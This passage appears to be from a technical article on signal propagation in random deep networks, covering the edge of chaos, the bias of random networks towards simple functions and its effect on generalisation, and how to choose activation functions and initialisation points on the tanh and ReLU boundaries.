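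Lee and colleagues also used the kernel to make predictions. They treated the random function as a prior, a statement of which functions are plausible before any data, and calculated the expected output for a new image given the training labels. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, accuracy was highest near the boundary between the phases and fell more steeply away from it in deeper networks. Vanishing or exploding gradients cannot explain this drop, because the calculation uses only linear algebra and no gradients. Lee and colleagues attribute it to the kernel, which carries information about the data only through its difference from its infinite-depth limit. In deep enough networks, this difference becomes too small for the computer to represent, and accuracy drops to chance.

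The kernel determines the probability of every possible set of outputs, and so how strongly a random network favours simple functions over complicated ones.

### What "expressive" measures

Poole and colleagues described chaotic networks as exponentially expressive, and later work still uses the term. *Task-specific programming of chaos in neural circuits* (2026) measures the "expressivity" of recurrent networks by the total turning of a curve of inputs and finds it much higher in chaotic phases. This measures how complicated a function the random weights already compute. Although the word suggests that the network can do more, a network can score highly and still be useless for almost any task.

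Deep chaotic networks at best memorise their training images. Schoenholz and colleagues described random networks as exponentially expressive, even though their own very deep networks could be trained only when initialised near the edge of chaos.

Poole and colleagues saw the sensitivity of chaotic networks to the weights in their early layers as another sign of expressivity, because small changes to those weights can produce many different functions. This sensitivity is a drawback for gradient descent, because a step is useful only if the function after it resembles the function before it.

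Raghu and colleagues froze all but one layer of a random hard-tanh network and trained that layer on MNIST. Accuracy was higher when the trained layer was lower down, with more random layers above it. Exponential growth in complexity cannot explain this result, because the network was not chaotic. Its weight variance was 1 and the slope of hard tanh is never more than 1, so χ₁ could not exceed 1.

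The initial phase does not fix the complexity of the trained network either. In another experiment by Raghu and colleagues, a convolutional network started with a weight variance of 2, at which trajectory length did not grow exponentially with depth. After training on CIFAR-10, the weights were larger in every layer and trajectory length did grow exponentially with depth, so the network had become more complex as it learned.

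*On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks* (2019) studies whether a learner can recover the function that a random network computes when each neuron outputs only the sign of its pre-activation. A second network of the same design could represent this function perfectly, but the paper proves that learnability falls exponentially with depth. If the depth grows faster than the logarithm of the network's size n, the outputs for any n^(1/4) inputs are close to independent, so a learner can infer little about the next label from those it has seen. In experiments with modern training methods, learning succeeded for shallow random networks and deteriorated sharply as they became deeper.

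This difficulty seems to require greater depth. *Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable* (2023) gives an algorithm that learns random networks of constant depth to any fixed accuracy in polynomial time, although the time rises steeply as the permitted error shrinks. The paper leaves open whether a similar algorithm exists for random networks whose depth grows with their size.

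## Weight variance, bias towards simple functions and generalisation

Many functions usually fit the same training set. If a classifier with two classes has learned the labels of 64 out of 128 possible inputs, 2^64 functions (about 2 × 10^19) agree with those labels and differ only on the other inputs. Most of them do no better than guessing on those other inputs, yet training usually finds one that does much better. One explanation is that random weights are already more likely to produce simple functions, and that training inherits this bias. In tanh networks, the strength of the bias depends on the weight variance, so comparing the ordered and chaotic phases can test this explanation.

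### Measuring a prior over functions

The prior over functions, P(f), is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights and biases computes the function f. To measure it, researchers often use Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are bits. A function of seven bits has 2^7 = 128 possible inputs, so one can write it as a string of 128 output bits, ordered from input 0000000 to 1111111. There are 2^128 such strings, or about 3 × 10^38.

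Each sample is a network with newly drawn random weights. Passing all 128 inputs through it gives a 128-bit string, with 1 where the output is positive and 0 elsewhere. The fraction of networks that produce a given string estimates that string's probability. If all functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of 3 × 10⁻³⁹, and no string would turn up twice in any feasible sample.

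The simplicity of a string also needs a measure. Its Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it, which no algorithm can compute in general. Lempel-Ziv complexity is a computable substitute that comes from data compression. An algorithm reads the string and cuts it into words, each of which is the shortest stretch that has not occurred before. If N_w is the number of words, averaged over reading the string forwards and backwards, the complexity is

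K = log₂(128) × N_w = 7 N_w

The two constant strings have K = 7 by definition. The alternating string 0101… consists of three words (0, 1 and a remainder that repeats what came before), so its complexity is 21. Random strings reach about 179, which is more than the 128 bits needed to write them out, so the measure overestimates complexity at the top of its range.

### The case for a built-in bias

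Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, sampled up to 10^10 networks with two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons. The functions that appeared again and again all had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r), where 89 is the natural logarithm of the number of functions. If this pattern continues to the rarest functions, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude.

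To explain the link with simplicity, they used a bound from algorithmic information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here a and b depend on the network but not on f. The bound holds because one can specify f by describing the network and its weight distribution, then giving a code of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits that picks out f. This description is short for a likely function, so likely functions must be simple. However, some simple functions are very unlikely. The bound also allows every function to be equally likely, so evidence of a bias has to come from experiment or a separate proof.

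A theorem of the type called PAC-Bayes connects the prior with accuracy on new data. Let P(S) be the probability that a random network labels all m examples in the training set S correctly. Suppose that a learner chooses among the functions that fit S with probabilities proportional to P(f). Then, with 99 per cent confidence over the choice of training set, its expected error rate ε on new inputs satisfies

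−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(S)) + ln(200m)) / (m − 1)

With 64 examples and a P(S) of one in a million, the error is at most 31 per cent. If all functions were equally likely, P(S) would be 2⁻⁶⁴ and the bound would be 57 per cent, which is higher than the error rate of random guessing.

Gradient descent does not choose functions by sampling weights at random, so Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that it is about equally likely to reach any setting of the weights that fits the training data. They could not show that the bias towards simple functions causes good generalisation, because a ReLU network's prior over functions barely changed when they changed the weight distribution.

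### How chaos weakens the bias

De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, proved this bias for wide random ReLU networks. For networks that sort strings of n bits into two classes, they calculated how many bits must be flipped to change the class. For a function chosen uniformly at random, one well-chosen flip is enough, or about two random flips. For a random ReLU network, the nearest string in the other class is on average at least √(n/(2π ln n)) flips away. The number of random flips needed grows in proportion to n, and was about n/3 in simulations. For strings of 1,000 bits, this means an average of at least about 5 well-chosen flips, or about 330 random ones.

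Both numbers depend on how steeply the correlation between two outputs falls as two identical inputs start to differ. For ReLU this slope is at most 1. De Palma and colleagues note that for tanh it can grow exponentially with depth, which reduces both numbers. Once the signals have settled, the slope is about χ₁^L, or 45 for the example network after 20 layers at a weight variance of 3.0. The number of random flips is roughly n/4 divided by the slope, according to a formula in the paper. For 1,000 bits, this gives 250 flips at a slope of 1 and about 6 in the chaotic tanh network.

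In *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, Yang and Salman (2019) showed that the bias can disappear. They repeated the sampling experiment with 10,000 networks of the same size. With ReLU, one function made up more than 10 per cent of the sample, but with the tanh-like error function and a weight variance of 4, no function appeared twice. This comparison alone is weak evidence that the bias is gone, because even with a strong bias, every function can be too rare to appear twice in 10,000 draws.

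Their analysis of the kernel is more convincing. If the input bits are −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1, every function of seven inputs can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of products of distinct inputs. The degree of a product is the number of inputs in it, so degree 0 is a constant and degree 1 is a single input. In a very wide random network, the coefficients of these products are independent Gaussian variables whose variance μ_k depends only on the degree k. A network is biased towards simple functions if the low degrees account for most of the total variance.

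For the ReLU networks, degree 0 held more than 80 per cent of the variance, so the bias was largely towards constant functions. The error-function networks without biases had variance only in odd degrees, and degree 1 held most of it at small weights. As the weight variance rose, the variance spread to higher degrees. With 32 layers and a weight variance of 4, all the odd degrees had equal μ_k. Such a network is equally likely to compute any of the 2^64 functions whose output changes sign when all the inputs do, regardless of their complexity.

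Yang and Salman also proved that μ_k never increases with degree among the even degrees or among the odd degrees, for any activation function, weight variance or depth. The preference for low degrees can therefore vanish, but it cannot reverse within either group.

### Varying the bias in tanh networks

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) used this effect to test whether the bias matters for generalisation. They weakened the bias of a tanh network by raising its weight variance, while keeping the architecture and data the same. The title of their paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, refers to the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They published a revised version in *Nature Communications* in 2025 as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*.

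Their main networks had seven input bits and 10 layers of 40 neurons. The standard deviation σ_w ranged from 1 to 8 (weight variances from 1 to 64). For each setting they drew 10^8 random networks and recorded the function each one computed. At σ_w = 1 the prior was almost the same as that of a ReLU network, with a few simple functions appearing very often. As σ_w increased, the most common functions became rarer. At σ_w = 4 and σ_w = 8, no function appeared more than once in the sample.

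They then grouped the functions by complexity K and calculated P(K), the total probability of all functions with that complexity. At σ_w = 1, P(K) was nearly flat, so a random network was about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one. At σ_w = 8, P(K) rose steeply with K, and almost all the sampled functions were complex.

When a referee asked where the change begins, Mingard and colleagues replied that the edge of chaos for tanh is at σ_w = 1, but that in ten-layer networks P(K) starts to deviate noticeably from a flat line only at about 1.5. They attributed the gap to the limited depth in their answer, which the journal published in its *Peer Review File*. The biases probably explain part of the gap, since the boundary is at σ_w = 1 only when there are none. The paper gives the standard deviation of the biases as 0.1σ_w in one place and 0.2σ_w in another, which puts the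 infinite-width boundary at a σ_w of about 1.2 or 1.4.

### Why a strong bias can still be too weak

Mingard and colleagues estimate that even at σ_w = 8, the simplest functions are about 10^25 times likelier than the average function. They could not measure this factor directly, so they extrapolated the straight part of the log P(K) curve to the lowest complexity and divided the resulting probability by the number of functions with that complexity. The average probability is 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so each of the simplest functions has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, or roughly one in 30 trillion randomly drawn networks.

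The bias fails to produce simple functions because there are so few of them. The number of strings with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, since each extra bit of description doubles the number of possible descriptions. If P(f) falls as 2^(−K), the two effects cancel and P(K) is flat. If P(f) falls more slowly, as 2^(−αK) with α below 1, then P(K) grows as 2^((1−α)K). For an ideal complexity measure that runs from 0 to 128 bits, this gives:

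| α | One simplest function compared with one of the most complex | All the most complex functions compared with all the simplest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10^38 times likelier | equally likely |
| 0.9 | 5 × 10^34 times likelier | 7,000 times likelier |
| 0.65 | 10^25 times likelier | 3 × 10^13 times likelier |
| 0 | equally likely | 3 × 10^38 times likelier |

If α falls from 1 to 0.9, any given simple function is still vastly more likely than any given complex one, but a random network now almost always computes a complex function. The factor of 10^25 at σ_w = 8 corresponds to an α of about 0.65.

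Some of the remaining bias may be useless for learning. Mingard and colleagues prove that the prior becomes exactly uniform when depth and σ_w both go to infinity. At finite σ_w, the bias terms leave a small correlation between the outputs for any two inputs, even in an infinitely deep network. If this correlation is 0.05, integrating over the part that all the outputs share gives a probability of about 10⁻¹³ that the network labels all 128 inputs 1. This is roughly 5 × 10^25 times the average probability of a function, so a slight correlation can account for a factor as large as the one they estimated. But such a network labels its inputs as if by tossing a biased coin, so all one can learn from the training labels about a new input is which label is more common.

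The same doubt applies to ReLU networks, since they are biased towards constant functions. In earlier work, Mingard and others compared functions with equal numbers of zeros and ones and found that simple ones such as 0101… were still much more common than average. The bias of ReLU networks is therefore more than a tendency to output one label.

### Training on half of the inputs

To see how the prior affects learning, Mingard and colleagues chose target functions of different complexities and trained networks on 64 randomly chosen inputs. They used a variant of stochastic gradient descent with cross-entropy loss. They stopped training as soon as a network fitted all 64 labels, then tested it on the other 64 inputs. For each target, they trained 1,000 networks from different random weights.

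On simple targets, networks that started at σ_w = 1 made far fewer errors than networks that started at σ_w = 8. The advantage shrank as the targets became more complex, and on very complex targets both did poorly. By comparison, a learner that chooses uniformly among all the functions that fit the training set is right half the time on new inputs, whatever the target. The function that networks found most often at σ_w = 1 was usually simpler than the target, while the functions they found at σ_w = 8 were usually more complex than the target.

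They then tried to predict the complexity of the trained network's function from the prior. By Bayes' rule, the probability of ending with complexity K after m training examples should be roughly proportional to

P(K) × (1 − ε(K))^m

where ε(K) is the error rate of the most accurate functions with that complexity. A function that is wrong on 10 per cent of inputs fits 64 random examples with a probability of only 0.9^64, or about 0.1 per cent, so the second factor favours functions close to the target. It depends only on the data, while P(K) depends only on the random network. The formula reproduced the main features of the measured distributions for both values of σ_w, for targets of different complexities and for different sizes of training set. It involves rough approximations, such as averaging over only the five most accurate functions at each complexity, though using one or fifty instead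 made little difference.

In another experiment, trained networks were discarded if their functions exceeded a maximum complexity. With 100 training examples and a fairly simple target, this hardly changed the average error at σ_w = 1, because networks that started there seldom found complex functions. Among 10,000 trained networks, the functions all had a complexity below about 70 when training started at σ_w = 1 and above that when it started at σ_w = 8.

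### Larger inputs and images

One referee objected that nobody uses a ten-layer network with seven binary inputs in practice. Mingard and colleagues answered that a simple model can isolate the phenomenon, as the Ising model does for magnetism, and that their small network can still represent all 2^128 functions. They also added a test with 128 input bits. According to the *Peer Review File*, ordinary networks still generalised on simple targets in this test, but networks with a slightly larger σ_w did not generalise at all.

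Fully connected tanh networks with 200 neurons per layer were trained on 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images until they fitted every training label. Their errors on new images increased with σ_w and with the number of layers, which ranged from 2 to 10, as the theory predicts for chaotic networks.

Lempel-Ziv complexity is unsuitable for images because they have no natural order, so Mingard and colleagues used the critical sample ratio, the fraction of images that have a differently labelled point within a small box around them. Across 20,000 random ten-layer networks, this ratio was typically much higher at σ_w = 2 than at σ_w = 1. Randomising the labels of 25 or 50 per cent of the training images, which makes the target more complex, reduced the advantage of the smaller σ_w.

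These experiments show a loss of generalisation that Xiao and colleagues also derived from the neural tangent kernel, without using any measure of complexity. The two accounts are compatible, because a random network whose outputs for different inputs are nearly independent usually computes a complex function.

### Does the prior cause the difference?

Changing σ_w affects the gradients and the starting point of training as well as the prior over functions. At σ_w = 8, infinite-width theory gives a stretch factor of about 4.4, so ten layers enlarge the squared gradient by a factor of nearly three million. Mingard and colleagues note that chaotic networks begin training at complex functions and may never reach a simple one, since training stops at the first function that fits. Poor generalisation at σ_w = 8 could therefore come from the path that training takes rather than from the low prior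 probability of simple functions.

ReLU networks provide a partial control, because increasing σ_w mainly rescales their outputs and hardly changes their prior. If large initial weights were harmful in themselves, ReLU networks should also generalise worse as σ_w increases. In the runs that Mingard and colleagues describe in the *Peer Review File*, ReLU networks trained with cross-entropy loss still performed well at large σ_w, which supports the explanation based on the prior. With squared-error loss, however, both ReLU and tanh networks generalised worse. They suggest that the size of the initial outputs matters more for squared error, where the targets have a fixed size. At least for ReLU networks trained with squared error, σ_w therefore affected generalisation without much change in the prior.

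Calculations that avoid ordinary training provide another check. Mingard and colleagues approximated the Bayesian prediction by training only the last layer of networks of width 16,384. The resulting functions had nearly the same distribution of complexity as those found by fully training much smaller networks. Lee and colleagues had earlier seen accuracy fall on the chaotic side in Gaussian-process predictions, which use no gradient descent. Mingard and others had also found earlier, on several architectures and datasets, that stochastic gradient descent reaches functions with roughly the probabilities that Bayes' rule predicts. These results suggest that the prior explains most of the difference between the phases, although the size of the effect in a training run also depends on the loss.

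Lowering σ_w below 1 did not strengthen the bias. In ten-layer networks P(K) stayed roughly flat, and Mingard and colleagues found no way to make the preference for simplicity substantially stronger. Very small weights make tanh nearly linear, and rescaling the weights of a linear network without bias terms leaves the signs of its outputs unchanged. Greater depth should have more effect if the network has bias terms. A very deep ordered network gives almost the same output for every input, so its prior must concentrate on the two constant functions.

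### Targets that the bias does not help with

A preference for simple functions helps only if the target is simple. Averaged over all 2^128 possible targets, every learner is right half the time on inputs it has not seen, so a network that does better on simple targets must do worse on others. Mingard and colleagues argue that real data are usually structured, which would partly explain why neural networks succeed. They cite estimates that MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, vary in only about 15 independent ways.

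Functions with short descriptions can also be improbable in random networks. The parity function, which is 1 when the number of ones in the input is odd, has a very short description, but flipping any input bit changes its value. De Palma and colleagues showed that its probability in a wide random ReLU network is exponentially small in the number of input bits. With five input bits, Mingard and colleagues trained tanh networks on 16 of the 32 inputs, and on parity the networks did worse than guessing. They also tried the function that is 1 when the last two bits are equal. Its output string is 1001 repeated eight times, yet it never appeared among 10^8 random networks, and trained networks generalised poorly on it. With seven bits and 100 of the 128 inputs for training, networks learned both kinds of function well, so enough data can overcome an unfavourable prior.

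More complex targets can also benefit from more depth. Yang and Salman calculated the depth at which each degree has its largest share of the variance, and found that for ReLU this depth increases with the degree. When they trained ReLU networks on polynomials of 128 inputs, the depth with the lowest loss also increased with the degree. Adding layers beyond that depth made the results worse.

### What training adds to the prior

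The infinite-width theory behind these calculations leaves out the new features that real networks learn during training. Mingard and colleagues accept that feature learning probably explains much of real networks' advantage over other methods on large datasets, but they treat this as separate from their own question of why networks with far more parameters than training examples generalise at all. Gaussian processes generalise without learning features.

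Another referee questioned whether that puzzle was still open, since kernel theory already predicts the error of very wide networks from the match between the kernel and the target. Mingard and colleagues replied that these calculations predict the size of the error but don't explain why kernels match real targets. Their counting argument offers an explanation, provided that real targets are simple, but it doesn't predict the precise error on a particular dataset.

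Gradient descent also favours simplicity in a way that a prior at initialisation leaves out. Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, found that simple networks trained to classify images first use correlations between pairs of pixels and only later use edges and other complicated patterns. In natural images, the strength of variation falls as a power law of spatial frequency. This greatly speeds up the learning of the complicated patterns, even when the power law does not help to distinguish the classes. The order and speed of learning thus depend on the statistics of the inputs, which do not enter P(f).

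A strong preference for simple features can be a drawback. In 2020, Shah and colleagues built a dataset in which each example joined an MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph, and either half was enough to determine the label. The networks they trained relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph made no difference. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same dataset and treats the leading spectral components of a trained network as its most important features. Some of these components respond to the photograph, so the network had learned the more complex feature even though its predictions did not reflect it.

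## Choosing an activation function and a point on the boundary

Training runs and the prior over functions are both reasons to initialise a network on or near the edge of chaos. For tanh, the edge is a line of weight and bias variances, and the example network has so far used only one point on it, a weight variance of 1.76 with a bias variance of 0.05. There is no such choice with ReLU, whose edge is a single point. Networks on the edge still make inputs more alike with depth, at a rate that depends on the activation function and the position on the line, so the best choice depends on how deep the network is.

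### Tracing the tanh boundary

Each point on the tanh boundary has its own steady signal size. To trace the line, one picks a value of q* and solves χ₁ = 1 and q_next = q* for the two variances. For q* = 0.31, the average of tanh² is 0.202 and the average squared slope is 0.680. The weight variance is then 1/0.680 = 1.47, and the bias variance is 0.31 − 1.47 × 0.202 = 0.013. Repeating this for other values gives:

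| Steady signal size q* | Average of tanh² | Average squared slope | Weight variance σ_w² | Bias variance σ_b² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.111 | 0.807 | 1.24 | 0.002 |
| 0.31 | 0.202 | 0.680 | 1.47 | 0.013 |
| 0.57 | 0.295 | 0.568 | 1.76 | 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.394 | 0.464 | 2.15 | 0.15 |

When q* is small, the bias variance σ_b² is the difference between two nearly equal numbers, so computing it requires averages with more significant figures than the table gives. Near the start of the line, Caesar finds that σ_b² is about 4q*³/3, so halving q* divides the bias variance by eight.

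### ReLU and its relatives

For ReLU, the average of φ² is q/2 and the average squared slope is 1/2, whatever the signal size. This gives

χ₁ = σ_w²/2,  q_next = (σ_w²/2) q + σ_b²

When the weight variance σ_w² is below 2, the signal size settles at σ_b²/(1 − σ_w²/2), which is 0.2 for σ_w² = 1.5 and σ_b² = 0.05. Without biases, the signal shrinks towards zero. When the weight variance is above 2, the signal grows without limit. At a weight variance of 3, each layer multiplies the signal size by 1.5, so it grows more than 600 million times over 50 layers.

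When σ_w² is exactly 2, the stretch factor is 1 for any bias variance, but each layer adds σ_b² to the signal size, so the size stays bounded only if σ_b² = 0. The boundary is therefore the single point σ_w² = 2, σ_b² = 0. Hayou and colleagues call it a "weak" edge of chaos because every signal keeps its size there instead of converging to a particular q*.

Without biases, the weight variance cancels out of the correlation map, which is

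c_next = c + (√(1 − c²) − c arccos c)/π

The added term is positive for every c below 1, which is why inputs become more alike even when gradients explode.

Leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a slope α instead of replacing them with zero. Without biases, its boundary is again a single point, σ_w² = 2/(1 + α²). This value is 1.88 for α = 0.25 and falls to 1 as α approaches 1 and the network becomes linear.

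GELU and Swish are smooth versions of ReLU. GELU multiplies z by the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is less than z, and Swish multiplies it by 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Both have a slope of 1/2 at zero, so their boundaries start at a weight variance of 4 with no biases. Unlike tanh, they have an unstable steady signal size, q*, on the first part of the boundary, up to a q* of about 3.6 for GELU according to Caesar. A signal slightly larger than q* grows from layer to layer until the network behaves like a ReLU network.

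The unmodified logistic sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), is a poor choice for a deep network. Its outputs lie between 0 and 1 and average 1/2, so all inputs share a large constant signal, which acts like a large bias and makes their representations more similar. Its slope never exceeds 1/4, so χ₁ can reach 1 only if the weight variance is at least 16, but at that variance the shared signal pushes the neurons to where the slope is much smaller. Numerical integration finds boundary points with a bias variance of zero or more only above a weight variance of about 103, although Caesar states that there are none. These points are useless in practice because typical pre-activations there are nearly 7 in magnitude, where the output is within about 0.001 of 0 or 1.

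### Where the standard rules fall

The usual initialisation rules set only the weight variance and keep the biases at or near zero, which puts them on the horizontal axis of the phase diagram. LeCun's rule, from the 1990s, gives each weight a variance of 1/N, and Glorot and Bengio's rule agrees with it when neighbouring layers have the same width. PyTorch's default is the recipe that Glorot and Bengio criticised in 2010.

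| Rule | σ_w² | Tanh without biases | ReLU without biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch default | 1/3 | small signals shrink to a third in each layer | signal shrinks to a sixth in each layer |
| LeCun, Glorot | 1 | start of the boundary; signal shrinks as 1/(2ℓ) | signal halves in each layer |
| He | 2 | chaotic, χ₁ about 1.10 | on the boundary |

The shrinkage in this table is in the signal size q, a mean square. PyTorch does add biases, with a variance of order 1/N. Combette and colleagues place this default in the ordered phase for sine networks, and it is also in the ordered phase for tanh, which has the same slope of 1 at zero. The stretch factor is close to 1/3, so ten layers shrink the squared distance between two inputs by a factor of about 59,000. In Caesar's training runs, 32-layer tanh networks with this weight variance never did better than guessing.

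He's rule is wrong for GELU and Swish, although people often use them as replacements for ReLU. For both functions, φ(z)² + φ(−z)² is less than z² for any nonzero z, so the average of φ² is always below q/2. With a weight variance of 2 and no biases, q therefore shrinks in every layer, and once it is small it roughly halves in each one.

### What happens exactly on the boundary

On the edge of chaos, only the curvature of the correlation map still brings two inputs together. Write ε for 1 − c. For a smooth activation function, Caesar's expansion of the map at χ₁ = 1 is

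ε_next = ε − κε²,  where κ = ½ σ_w² q* E[φ″(√q* z)²]

Taking the reciprocal of both sides gives 1/ε_next ≈ 1/ε + κ when κε is small. Each layer adds κ to 1/ε, so after ℓ layers

ε_ℓ = ε_0 / (1 + κ ε_0 ℓ)

At great depth this approaches 1/(κℓ), regardless of ε_0. Hayou and colleagues proved this limit for a broad class of activation functions, including tanh and Swish, and wrote it as β_q/ℓ, where β_q = 1/κ.

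ReLU behaves differently because of its kink. Let θ be the angle between the two signals, so that c = cos θ. The term added by the ReLU correlation map is then (sin θ − θ cos θ)/π, or about θ³/(3π) for small angles. Since ε is about θ²/2, each layer reduces θ by about θ²/(3π) and so adds 1/(3π) to 1/θ. The angle falls as 3π/ℓ, and

ε_ℓ ≈ 9π²/(2ℓ²)

Inputs thus become alike faster in ReLU networks than in smooth ones, as 1/ℓ² instead of 1/ℓ. To see what this does to the data, take one pair of inputs with ε = 0.4 and a pair of near-duplicates with ε = 0.01. The first ε is 40 times the second. After 100 layers on the boundary, these formulas give:

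| Network | ε of the first pair | ε of the near-duplicates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh, q* = 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.0098 | 22 |
| tanh, q* = 0.57 | 0.054 | 0.0086 | 6 |
| ReLU | 0.0037 | 0.0016 | 2 |

In the ReLU network, the last layer hardly distinguishes near-duplicates from pictures of different things.

Hayou and colleagues trained networks with 200 layers of 300 neurons, initialised on the boundary. After 100 epochs, test accuracy on MNIST was 93.6 per cent with ReLU and 97.2 per cent with tanh, and on CIFAR-10 it was 36.6 and 44.1 per cent. On MNIST the gap was much wider early in training, with ReLU at 67 per cent and tanh at 90 per cent after ten epochs. Networks initialised in the ordered phase stayed at about 10 per cent, the accuracy of random guessing. These results fit the power laws, although ReLU and tanh differ in more than how fast they bring inputs together.

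### How large a signal to use

A larger q* pushes more neurons into the curved part of tanh, which makes the network more nonlinear but also increases κ. At the four points in the first table, κ is 0.022, 0.072, 0.16 and 0.32.

A very small q* is also a problem, because tanh is then almost linear over the inputs it receives and the network starts out nearly linear. Martens, Ballard and colleagues (2021) point out in *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* that the weights of such a network must change a lot before it can compute anything much more complicated than a linear function.

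Hayou and colleagues proposed choosing the point where β_q is about equal to the depth L, or κL ≈ 1. They had proved that one layer changes the correlation by at most κ, so L layers change it by at most κL. To test the rule, they trained tanh networks on MNIST from many points on the boundary and looked for the best standard deviation of the biases. At 30 layers the best value was 0.080 and the rule gave 0.071; at 200 layers they were 0.020 and 0.022.

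Caesar measured the limit more directly. He sent 128 pairs of inputs, with ε spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 1, through the same random tanh network. He then estimated how much information the final ε of a pair carried about its initial ε. At 40 layers this information was the same as in a linear network up to a q* of somewhere between 0.1 and 0.3, and fell beyond that. The fall began once the network had compressed the range of ε by a factor of about e, which happens at

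κL ≈ 2

The formula for ε_ℓ makes this plausible, because it implies that L layers reduce the ratio of the largest ε to the smallest by a factor of about 1 + κL, which is 3 at κL = 2. For particular depths, Caesar solves for the compression itself rather than for κL = 2, and obtains q* = 0.31 at 32 layers and 0.14 at 96. For very deep tanh networks, κ is about 2q*², so q* should fall roughly as 1/√L.

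The limit of 2 was measured on random tanh networks, using an information estimate that treats the scatter between pairs as Gaussian noise. It marks where information starts to be lost, which may not be where training works best. In Caesar's training scans, accuracy was best when the logarithm of the compression was between 0.5 and 1. Hayou and colleagues' κL ≈ 1 falls within that range, since the approximate formula gives a logarithm of ln 2, or 0.69. The two rules therefore nearly agree, and a κL between 1 and 2 is reasonable for a plain tanh network. In the example network at q* = 0.57, κL exceeds 2 after only 12 layers.

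Saturation also limits q*. *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* (2023) reports that points on the tanh boundary do not train equally well within about 100 epochs. Learning suffers when the variances are too far beyond the line of uniformity, along which the final layer's activations are spread most evenly between −1 and +1. In a wide network whose signals have settled, the spread is most even at q* ≈ 0.76. At that point κL reaches 2 after about nine layers, so saturation is the tighter limit only in shallow networks. The paper reports the same effect in shallow and narrow networks, where correlations have too few layers to decay much.

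A small q* also requires changing the first layer. Inputs scaled to a mean square of 1 would enter a network meant for q* = 0.14 with a signal size of about 1.24, and the signal would take several layers to settle. Caesar avoids this by giving each first-layer weight a variance of (q* − σ_b²)/d, where d is the number of input components.

### The one point that works at infinite depth

As depth increases, the limit moves along the boundary towards its start, where the weight variance is 1 and there are no biases. Combette and colleagues reached the same point by letting the width and then the depth go to infinity. For bounded activation functions such as tanh and sine, they showed that this point is the only practical setting where the final correlation depends on the initial one. Everywhere else on the boundary, the correlation goes to 1.

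The boundary's starting point differs from the others because the signal there keeps shrinking. In a tanh network, the signal size q is about 1/(2ℓ) after ℓ layers, so the deeper layers are almost linear. The correlation changes at each layer by an amount of order q², or 1/ℓ², and the sum of these changes stays finite over infinitely many layers. At any other point on the boundary, the limiting signal size q* is positive, so the curvature of the correlation map stays the same at every layer and eventually erases the initial differences between inputs.

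This argument requires the activation function's second derivative to be zero at the origin. Otherwise, the change in correlation at each layer is of order q instead of q², and the sum of these changes, which are proportional to 1/ℓ, diverges. When Combette and colleagues added half of sin² to a sine activation, the correlations collapsed whatever their initial values, whereas they persisted with plain sine.

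The result is compatible with the conclusion of Schoenholz and colleagues that networks can be arbitrarily deep if they start close enough to the edge of chaos, because the two claims concern different things. At any finite depth on the boundary, ε is still about 1/(κL), far above rounding error, and in infinitely wide networks gradients neither vanish nor explode. The neural tangent kernel also stays well conditioned, so gradient descent can still fit the training data. However, the information about which inputs were similar at the start disappears. Moving far enough towards the start of the line preserves that information at any chosen depth, but no fixed point with a positive q* preserves it at every depth.

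At the zero-bias point, the stretch factor at layer ℓ is about 1 − 2q, or 1 − 1/ℓ, so the squared gradient falls roughly in proportion to 1/L over L layers. Combette and colleagues proved such a power-law decay. It is mild compared with the exponential decay of the ordered phase, but the deeper layers also add little nonlinearity. For a network of known depth, a small positive q* is usually a better compromise.

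### Reshaping the activation function

Instead of moving along the boundary, one can change the activation function to suit the depth. This is especially useful for ReLU, which has no boundary line to move along.

Martens and colleagues called their method Deep Kernel Shaping. It replaces φ(x) with

γ(φ(αx + β) + δ)

where α, β, γ and δ are constants that stay fixed during training. Every layer with the same activation function uses the same constants, but their values depend on the structure of the whole network. They can be absorbed into the weights and biases, so the network can still represent exactly the same functions.

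*Deep Learning without Shortcuts* (Zhang, Botev and Martens, 2022) summarises the four conditions that the four constants satisfy. A signal of size 1 keeps that size, and the variance map has slope 1 there, which reduces errors from finite width. The correlation map of the whole network sends 0 to 0 and has a slope ζ slightly greater than 1 at c = 1. These last two conditions keep the correlation map close to a straight line, so the network roughly preserves how similar inputs are to each other. If ζ were exactly 1, the network would be linear, so a typical choice is 1.5.

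In a plain network of L layers, the slope ζ of the whole map is χ₁^L. A ζ of 1.5 at 100 layers therefore means a χ₁ of about 1.004, which is just inside the chaotic phase. This does no harm because the squared gradient grows by a factor of only 1.5 over the whole network.

With this method, Martens and colleagues trained networks without skip connections or normalisation layers on ImageNet about as fast as standard residual networks (ResNets), which have both. It worked even with the logistic sigmoid. The speed also depended on K-FAC, an optimiser that uses an estimate of the loss's curvature, but K-FAC alone was not enough. The networks were somewhat less accurate than ResNets on new images.

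Deep Kernel Shaping does not fully work with ReLU, because scaling the input of a ReLU has the same effect as scaling its output and one of the four constants becomes redundant. Zhang and colleagues therefore used leaky ReLU and chose its negative slope α from the depth. The correlation map of a leaky ReLU layer on the boundary is

c_next = c + s (√(1 − c²) − c arccos c)/π,  where s = (1 − α)²/(1 + α²)

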